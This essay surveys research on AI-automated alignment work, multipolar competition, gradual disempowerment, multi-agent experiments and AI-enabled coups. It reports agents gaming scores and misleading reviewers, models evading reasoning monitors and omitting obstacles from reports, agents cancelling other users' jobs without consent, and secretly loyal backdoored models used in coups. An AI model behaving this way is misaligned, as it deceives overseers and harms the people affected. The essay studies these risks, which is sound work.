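The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment work comes from an Anthropic study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. The agents could read each other's results.

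The agents improved the scores for all ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Nearly all of the gains held up when an AI auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

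Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. The study therefore shows that AI can search cheaply through many possible fixes, but it is weak evidence about whether AI has better ideas than people.

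The search worked because people had already chosen the ten problems and decided how to score them. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Failures that nobody has noticed yet have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues also warn that the most serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. In that case, alignment could fall behind general ability even if AI was doing research on both.

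The monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In ten cases they built training data that imitated the test, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports. But Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might get further.

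In a test directly relevant to whether AI can align its successors, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. It used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods have used hundreds of thousands or more.

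The result is encouraging, but the study was an easy test of the successor problem. The two models were almost equal in ability, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The reported score was also the one Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a real successor would go through. The study supports having AI fix known, measurable faults now, provided that people keep choosing the measures and checking for cheating.

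Choosing what to work on is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. Random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on a test of this size, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. All the other models tested, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from guessing.

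Some of the models' errors were crude. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The human benchmark is also unreliable. Before Baig and colleagues filtered the data, researchers who rated the proposals alone agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the raters discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgements. The models had no such discussion. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the models or the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

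TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, who could be wrong. If experts often disagree about which safety research is worth doing, nobody has a reliable standard for training AI to choose it. People should not hand that choice to AI yet, though they may be only modestly better at it. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, so models may improve.

The same weakness has appeared in whole projects. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave leading AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what was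 good enough to publish and were slow to abandon dead ends. The study covered only two projects, but a different model made nearly all the same mistakes.

Research reports from AI systems are useful only if people can trust them, and newer models may be getting harder to check. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November safety report on its two latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has publicly released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of noticing when it was being tested, and in some cases it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A laboratory that relied on such a model to vouch for its successor would need another way to find out what the model had left out.

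The later problems are more like deciding what to research than fixing a fault that can be measured. Nobody has a benchmark for a fair division of power between countries or for the rights an AI system should have, and people who study such questions disagree. The argument for deferral depends on a superintelligence being far better at these questions than any person, and it might be. But the abilities that have advanced first are ones that computers can score, such as writing code and proving theorems, and these also speed up AI research. If that order holds, rapid change will begin before AI can give reliable advice on the questions that change raises.

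## What could go wrong if many powerful AIs and their owners compete?

An AI system that faithfully serves its owner can still leave the owner worse off, because rivals have AI systems too. A company may replace its managers with AI only because a competitor has, and a government may put software in charge of its air defences only because a rival government has. Writers on AI call a world multipolar if many actors hold powerful AI, and unipolar if one actor dominates. In a multipolar world, every system could follow its instructions and together they could still produce a result that no owner wanted.

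### Industries that can do without people

Critch, whose 2024 forecast put more weight on this danger than on losing control of the first systems, had described the mechanism three years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells it as a story about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Software takes over most of the work of managers. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster, so the others have to adopt it or lose business.
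2. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another. Between them they supply materials, buildings, power and robot-made goods, so they can keep running without anything from companies that employ people. Within a few years they replace nearly all their staff.
3. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much.
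4. By the time people are sure that the companies no longer work for them, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
5. The companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance.

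He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's. Similarly, making one company behave better may achieve little while all companies face the same pressure to produce.

Humanity could die out in this scenario without anyone wanting it, but Critch thinks some people would accept that outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he described researchers who told him that smarter machines would naturally replace humanity and that nothing could be done about it. By 2024 he guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, felt all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations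 with hundreds of colleagues. This is thin evidence, since people say things in conversation that they would never act on.

Critch expects people with this attitude to gain power as the economy automates, because they will hand over work that others hold back. He expects AI to eventually replace them too, and industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education, to shrink compared with those that serve machines. Fewer companies would then make money from keeping people alive, and fewer would lobby for laws to protect them. He wants people to keep the industries that serve them strong enough to defend human interests.

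### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. People deliberately steer economies, cultures and states, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people to run. Kulveit and colleagues think most of us underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

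In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent. Workers spend their pay on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, people lose most of the income that gives companies a reason to serve them. They might still live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for land and energy, and people could struggle to buy food even as the economy boomed.

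Human skill in a job could start to decline before AI can do that job well. If people expect AI to take over translation, students have little reason to study it and employers have little reason to train translators.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear as their communities lost out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted its conversations online, developers trained later models on those posts, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

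Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect, and AI police could stop protests before they grew. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. That suggests the danger is greatest where institutions are weak when AI arrives.

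A loss in one of these systems can spread to the others. Suppose AI destroys most wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but the government no longer depends on them, and officials could threaten to cut off their payments. If people instead ask the government to protect culture from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this. They suggest starting by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

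This is an argument about incentives, and there is little data to test it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated the spread from one system to another, but the results follow from the equations he chose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a large part of the work, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

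### What it costs to keep people in charge

Competition could push a country to give up human control. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. The first lets AI make nearly all its investment decisions and grows by 30 per cent a year, about the pace of the self-copying factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy calculation. The second could require people to approve every major decision, but the delays would cut its growth to 24 per cent. Or it could let AI decide but spend on its people's welfare 5 per cent of what it would otherwise have reinvested, which would cut growth to 28.5 per cent.

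| The second country's policy | Growth a year | Share of the two economies after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve major decisions | 24% | 38% | 28% |
| AI decides, and 5% of reinvestment goes to people | 28.5% | 47% | 44% |

These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate that looking after people is cheap in a fast-growing economy, while waiting for them to make decisions could be expensive. Each year, the second country's leaders could cite six extra points of growth as a reason to drop the approvals. An agreement that both countries require approvals would remove this pressure, because neither would fall behind.

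### Would aligned AI warn its owners?

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the companies in Critch's story are simply misaligned. An AI chief executive that truly served its shareholders would tell the board that the company had stopped benefiting them. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to build factories. Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want.

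Critch replied that the board would have chosen the drift. In this scenario, the AI at first meets the directors regularly to ask what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to decide alone, even after it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating this way, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. An AI that gets each decision right 99.99 per cent of the time is almost certain to get some of a million decisions wrong.

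Another commenter thought the great powers would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy and even more of the AI industry. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats much smaller than extinction, and have avoided nuclear war with each other. If trustworthy AI advisers told their leaders that competition would kill everyone, including them, the parties would be few enough to make a deal.

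Critch answered that no single step would look alarming enough to bring the leaders together. A business culture focused only on growth could spread in one country and make it richer. By the time its rival felt threatened, the culture would be too influential for the first country's leaders to suppress, and the rival would let a similar one grow. Christiano asked why companies that cared only about growth would do better than companies whose owners also wanted people to thrive, since both could reinvest their profits. Critch suggested that the growth-driven companies would cooperate with each other more easily, but Christiano did not see why competing companies would share their advantages.

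This part of Critch's argument is weak because he never gave a convincing example of that cooperation. The delay caused by human approval is a more plausible reason for indifferent companies to win. But better alignment would shorten the delay, because an AI that understood its owners well could act on their wishes without asking each time. The danger Critch describes is therefore greatest if AI can run a company but can't be trusted without frequent checks.

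### Could owners keep their share by copying?

Some critics of gradual disempowerment rely on what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumes that if a ruthless investor finds a good way to gain wealth or influence, an aligned AI can use the same method for an owner with better aims. If so, people who start with a third of the world's capital should expect to keep about a third of it, whatever they eventually want to do with it.

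Christiano gave an example of how slowly generous owners would lose their share of the world's wealth. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99 per cent of income, the share of someone who saves 95 per cent would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share would fall by only about a third. A society could therefore afford to support its people for a very long time.

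This protects people who own capital. Someone who lives on wages has nothing for an AI to invest, so Kulveit and colleagues' worry about lost wages remains unless governments share out ownership or income. One critic who thought owners would keep control also thought power might become extremely unequal. He thought unrestrained industry might even boil the oceans, though he expected protecting people from this to be affordable.

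One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but said that much depends on how hard it is to coordinate, because people may knowingly enter a race if avoiding it is too difficult. He imagined a government with a slightly superhuman AI whose factions compete to rewrite its instructions. The AI ends up pursuing growth for one part of the state, and everyone else permanently loses influence. Because the AI's owner in this scenario is a divided institution, it is unclear whose strategy the AI should copy.

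In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a world where people have solved alignment and nobody needs human labour. He asked whether people with good values could still lose to those with the "locust-like" goal of growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Owners who want beauty or happiness can pursue growth in the same way for a while and spend their wealth on those things later. But some values limit how a person is willing to grow. Someone who refuses to use workers that suffer, for example, is at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasts.

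The damage would depend partly on whether settlers in space could defend what they held. One reader of the talk estimated that letting locusts expand freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but thought serious safeguards would be needed if attackers had the advantage in space.

### Would voters resist, and would there be time?

Most voters would oppose their own extinction, and voters hold most political power in democracies. One commenter on Critch's forecast concluded that the real obstacle would be agreeing that the danger exists and deciding what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a slow decline would give people years to use it.

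Kulveit and colleagues think that people would find it hard to act in time because the early stages could look like success, with less crime, better public services and perhaps higher incomes. By the time voters wanted change, the government might no longer need their taxes or fear their protests. In one version of Critch's story, people do ask officials to shut down the automated companies, but that would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

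Voters therefore have the best chance of resisting while companies and governments still need people, which favours passing laws early, such as rules that keep people in certain public offices. Critch's story assumes that most companies quickly adopt the most efficient methods, but large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can refuse to deal with machines. These delays would give voters more time to notice what was happening.

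A faster catastrophe could still come first, and Critch conceded that this could happen in the next decade. Kulveit's co-author agreed that fast change would make the gradual scenario less plausible, but added that society's own misalignment could still be a second problem after AI alignment is solved.

### War and new weapons

Christiano also worries about competition, but he thinks the most obvious dangers are a scramble for space without secure property rights and war between blocs that reinvest at different rates. Better treaties would help with both, even if every AI were perfectly obedient.

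The two-country example shows why a country that expects to fall behind might attack. Suppose the second country requires human approval and expects its share to shrink to 28 per cent. While the two are still equal, it has an even chance of winning a war. If the war would destroy 30 per cent of everything, it can expect half of the remaining 70 per cent, or 35 per cent. On this crude calculation, it would do better by fighting now than by declining peacefully. A deal to share the gains would remove the motive only if the weaker country trusted it. A faster AI transition makes this worse because the gap opens sooner.

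Defensive technology can also make war more likely. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of them. The remaining 40 are enough to deter an attacker. If AI helps a rival build a missile defence that stops 95 per cent of warheads, only two of those 40 would get through, compared with 20 if the country fired all 400 first. The defence therefore protects the rival best if the rival strikes first. The threatened country might respond by building more missiles, keeping them ready to launch at shorter notice, or attacking before the defence is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly to avoid this kind of instability.

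*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that faster research will produce new weapons of mass destruction, including engineered diseases, drone swarms and perhaps weapons nobody has thought of yet. If such weapons become cheap, many more groups could use them. Suppose each group with access has a one in 1,000 chance of using a weapon in any year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent a year. With 100, it is almost 10 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a decade. One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' argument was optimistic that people could protect themselves from biological weapons within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI, but feared the period before those defences were ready.

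Speed also leaves leaders less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history sped up tenfold, so that President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Leaders might hand such decisions to AI to gain time. A commenter on Critch's story described how this could end in disaster even if both sides' AIs obey. Each country's AI advises its leaders to threaten automatic retaliation, sincerely predicting that the threat will prevent war. A crisis then triggers retaliation on both sides, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. Another commenter replied that an AI capable of running a war should also be able to forecast this outcome. But leaders could easily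 assume that an AI that is brilliant at engineering is also good at diplomacy, so the reply is reassuring only if they test forecasting and bargaining directly.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, because even perfect software would have treated 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharged the rest at $500 each, an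 average of $1,445.

Teams of copies of an AI agent tended to sacrifice more patients to save money than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A single agent's good behaviour was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

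Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing harm statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The agents were mostly keeping to their assigned tasks, which is usually what developers want. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety goals.

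The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. All five models were Anthropic's, and every agent worked towards the same goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about rival owners.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to competition by giving each user a separate agent. They compared these groups with a single agent serving everyone, across 77 scenarios involving shared computing budgets, clinic appointments, group bookings and a queue for software changes. The separate agents did worse overall in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, groups running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for one agent serving everyone. Those groups achieved 7 per cent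 when their agents could not communicate with each other.

Some agents failed by being passive. As groups of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba had the opposite fault, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, a small example of aggressive behaviour being rewarded.

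Better rules often helped. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from about 70 to 95 per cent when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. One agent serving everyone achieved 84 per cent. Adding a lead agent improved every group that shared a computing budget. In the group bookings, agents often committed before reading messages from the others, and requiring them to read first fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs.

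In these short simulations, compromise was possible and no agent could gain lasting power over another. They support Critch's claim that sensible choices by individual agents can add up to a bad result, but they do not show that competition would gradually push people out of the economy. The remedies worked because the experimenters could appoint a leader or impose a rule on everyone. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to do this where separate users' agents meet by chance, and no authority could appoint a safety lead over the armies of the United States and China.

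## What could go wrong if one group gets far ahead?

A country or company far ahead of everyone else could end the competition that makes a multipolar world dangerous. It could enforce a ban on a weapon, or slow its own AI research without fearing that a rival would catch up. But it could use the same power to rule everyone else, perhaps forever.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to allow "complete world domination", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him. The definition doesn't set a size for the lead. A country with an economy ten times the size of its rival's might still be unable to dominate that rival if the rival could retaliate with nuclear missiles. A much smaller economic lead could be enough if the country also had a reliable missile defence.

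### How a small lead can grow

Under ordinary growth, a head start stays the same size in percentage terms. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year and one is a year ahead, it will always be 3 per cent larger. A wider gap opens if their growth rates differ. If the US economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3 per cent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

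*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a toy model in which the gap widens even though both sides follow the same path. Growth itself speeds up over time, so that the follower's output is E(t) = e^(t²). The leader is c units of time further along the same curve, so its output is e^((t+c)²). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's relative size:

R(t) = e^((t+c)² − t²) = e^(2ct + c²)

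With a lead of one unit, the leader is e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The leader pulls away because it is always first to reach the faster part of the curve.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lead:

| Lead (c) | Leader's relative size at t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 1.01 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
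| 0.5 units | 1.3 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 unit | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say how long a unit of time is. If it is one year, a six-month lead makes the leader's economy 9.5 times larger than the follower's at t = 2, when the follower's economy is doubling every two months. If it is five years, the same lead makes the leader's economy only 1.5 times larger, and the follower's economy is doubling about every ten months. So a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming only if growth is extraordinarily fast.

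The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers hire the leader's staff, read its papers, steal its software and buy its products to see how they work. If copying halves the follower's lag for every unit the follower moves along the curve, a leader that starts one unit ahead is 3.5 times larger than the follower at t = 1, 2.9 times at t = 2 and 2.2 times at t = 3.

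Growth cannot speed up forever either. Once the leader runs into physical limits, the follower can catch up, unless the leader has used its lead to prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to do this: buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, covering the high seas with solar farms, filing patents on a huge scale, and shaping the rules while it still has unusual influence. The follower might respond with sabotage or war, and a government could take control of a company that got too far ahead. The model leaves out all of these possibilities.

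### How large the leads are in late 2026

Computing power is harder to copy than software. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects this to reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

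That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's on the same power. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow but not to close this decade.

The Horinger site makes up less than 2 per cent of the computing available to China, though, going by an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. It expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on chips designed in the United States.

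The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, which the institute estimates would put American models about 13 months ahead. But *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute puts the actual lead at about six and a half months, because Chinese developers recover roughly half the gap through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected accusations that its developers do this maliciously.

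Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly abilities spread beyond the leading companies. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka's measurements of their lag, which he calculates from when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi was 64 days behind at its release, and the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the newest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

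Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The two groups ran different tests on different models, so the results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

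All these comparisons use released models, so they probably understate the leaders' advantage. Anthropic had Mythos-class models about four months before their general release. The figures also do not measure the best company's lead over its closest rival, which matters more for whether one company could dominate.

On this evidence, nobody is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but a lead of the same length could matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran ten times as fast and rivals took as long to copy the leader as they do now, a six-and-a-half-month lead would amount to more than five years of progress at today's pace. If copying also became ten times as fast, the lead would shrink to about three weeks and the leader's advantage would be no greater than it is today. A leader could slow copying by keeping its best systems private, because rivals need to query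 a model to distil it.

### Coups with loyal machines

A group could do lasting harm by taking over just one powerful country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do their work. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden describe three ways such a takeover, which they call an AI-enabled coup, could happen.

- **AI loyal to one leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. He then ignores an election result or a court ruling, and nobody in the chain of command objects. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure.
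- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody inside an AI company secretly trains a model to serve that person's interests. The model behaves normally in tests and helps to build its successors, which inherit the loyalty. The government later buys these systems for its army without knowing whom they serve.
- **Exclusive access to decisive abilities.** A few company leaders or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves. They can then put the equivalent of millions of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers to work on seizing power, while the people who might resist have nothing comparable.

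These methods reinforce each other. Company leaders with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it to make the systems that the army buys secretly loyal to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an outsider who successfully hacks an automated army takes command of it, whereas an ordinary attack destroys its equipment. They add that a company at the technological frontier might build its own army, and could do so very quickly if robots can build the factories.

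Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help with coups, and to enforce this before AI becomes capable enough to help with one. Armies could buy systems from several companies, so no single developer could corrupt them all. Independent auditors could search training data and models for hidden loyalties. Legislators, courts and other agencies could have access to the most capable systems, so a president's office would not be the only one with expert help.

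Giving more people a capability makes it harder for one group to use it to dominate the rest, but it also makes smaller-scale misuse more likely. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Giving a capability to courts and legislators but not to the public avoids much of this problem.

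A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and secret plans, and they could not easily ask other people to check those systems. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power they had seized for the plotters.

### Who controls a leading laboratory

The danger of exclusive access depends on who has it, so a laboratory's ownership and voting rules matter. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune reported that its structure would give public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own.

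The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would not reduce their voting power. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to abandon safety for profit. It also lets very few people decide most questions, and the public has to rely on their character and on the trust. At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial arm.

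Neither arrangement determines who can give orders to an unreleased model at a given moment. An engineer with no shares may be able to instruct it alone even if a founder with full voting control cannot. Preventing a coup by people inside a laboratory therefore depends more on records of every instruction, approval by several people for sensitive uses, and monitoring that the leadership cannot switch off.

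### How rulers could make their power last

Past dictatorships usually ended when the ruler died, supporters changed sides or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI could remove these limits. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

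Loyal AI soldiers and police would protect the regime from its own people. Better surveillance and lie detection would help it find opponents before they could organise. Neither requires the ruler to keep a large group of supporters happy, so the ruler would have much less reason to compromise.

Copying would protect the regime's values from changing over time. Suppose it keeps nine copies of its AI's instructions, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. Once a year, machines compare the copies and restore any that differ from the majority. A single copy would have a 63 per cent chance of corruption within a century. With nine, the majority fails only if at least five are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 80 million each year. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so somebody with access to all nine copies could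 still change them.

Even perfectly preserved instructions need interpretation when circumstances change. Courts have changed the meaning of constitutions this way without changing the text. A regime could prevent such shifts in meaning by also saving the AI that interprets its instructions and consulting fresh copies of it. Rulers might also use future technology to make their own beliefs, or their children's, harder to change.

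Binding commitments could make an arrangement permanent even if nobody was in overall control. Two countries might program their automated armies to enforce a treaty, or hand enforcement to a third set of machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could stay in force indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. A country might also commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against any attack, even if retaliation would destroy that country too.

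The same tools could preserve good arrangements. Surveillance could catch people planning a coup or a biological attack, and an unbreakable treaty could stop the winner of an AI race from abandoning its promise to share power. But people might make an arrangement permanent before they have time to find out whether it is wrong.

Foreign enemies are the hardest threat for a locked-in regime to remove. It can preserve its values by copying them, but a rival with comparable technology could still defeat it. Extreme lock-in by force therefore probably requires a decisive strategic advantage, or an agreement among all the major powers to set up a single institution. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a world government formed during an intelligence explosion could last an extremely long time because it would have no foreign rivals, so the wording of its constitution would matter a great deal.

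### Claims on space

A leading group could gain a permanent advantage without a war by claiming resources in space. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology, and the modern state still draws much of its power from that land. The resources beyond Earth are far larger. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would provide more than a billion times as much energy as people use today.

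A company that reached the resources in space first could grow until it dwarfed everyone on Earth, without taking anything from them. It could also build its equipment in space, while later arrivals would have to launch theirs from Earth.

Other star systems might be even harder to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a calculation that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light, about one for each reachable galaxy, would use less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Since nothing can travel faster than light, rivals who noticed the launch too late might never catch the probes. Settlers could then defend a star system with a cloud of dust, because hitting the dust at nearly the speed of light would destroy a spacecraft. Nobody has tested any of this, and it assumes that a very small probe could build a civilisation when it arrived.

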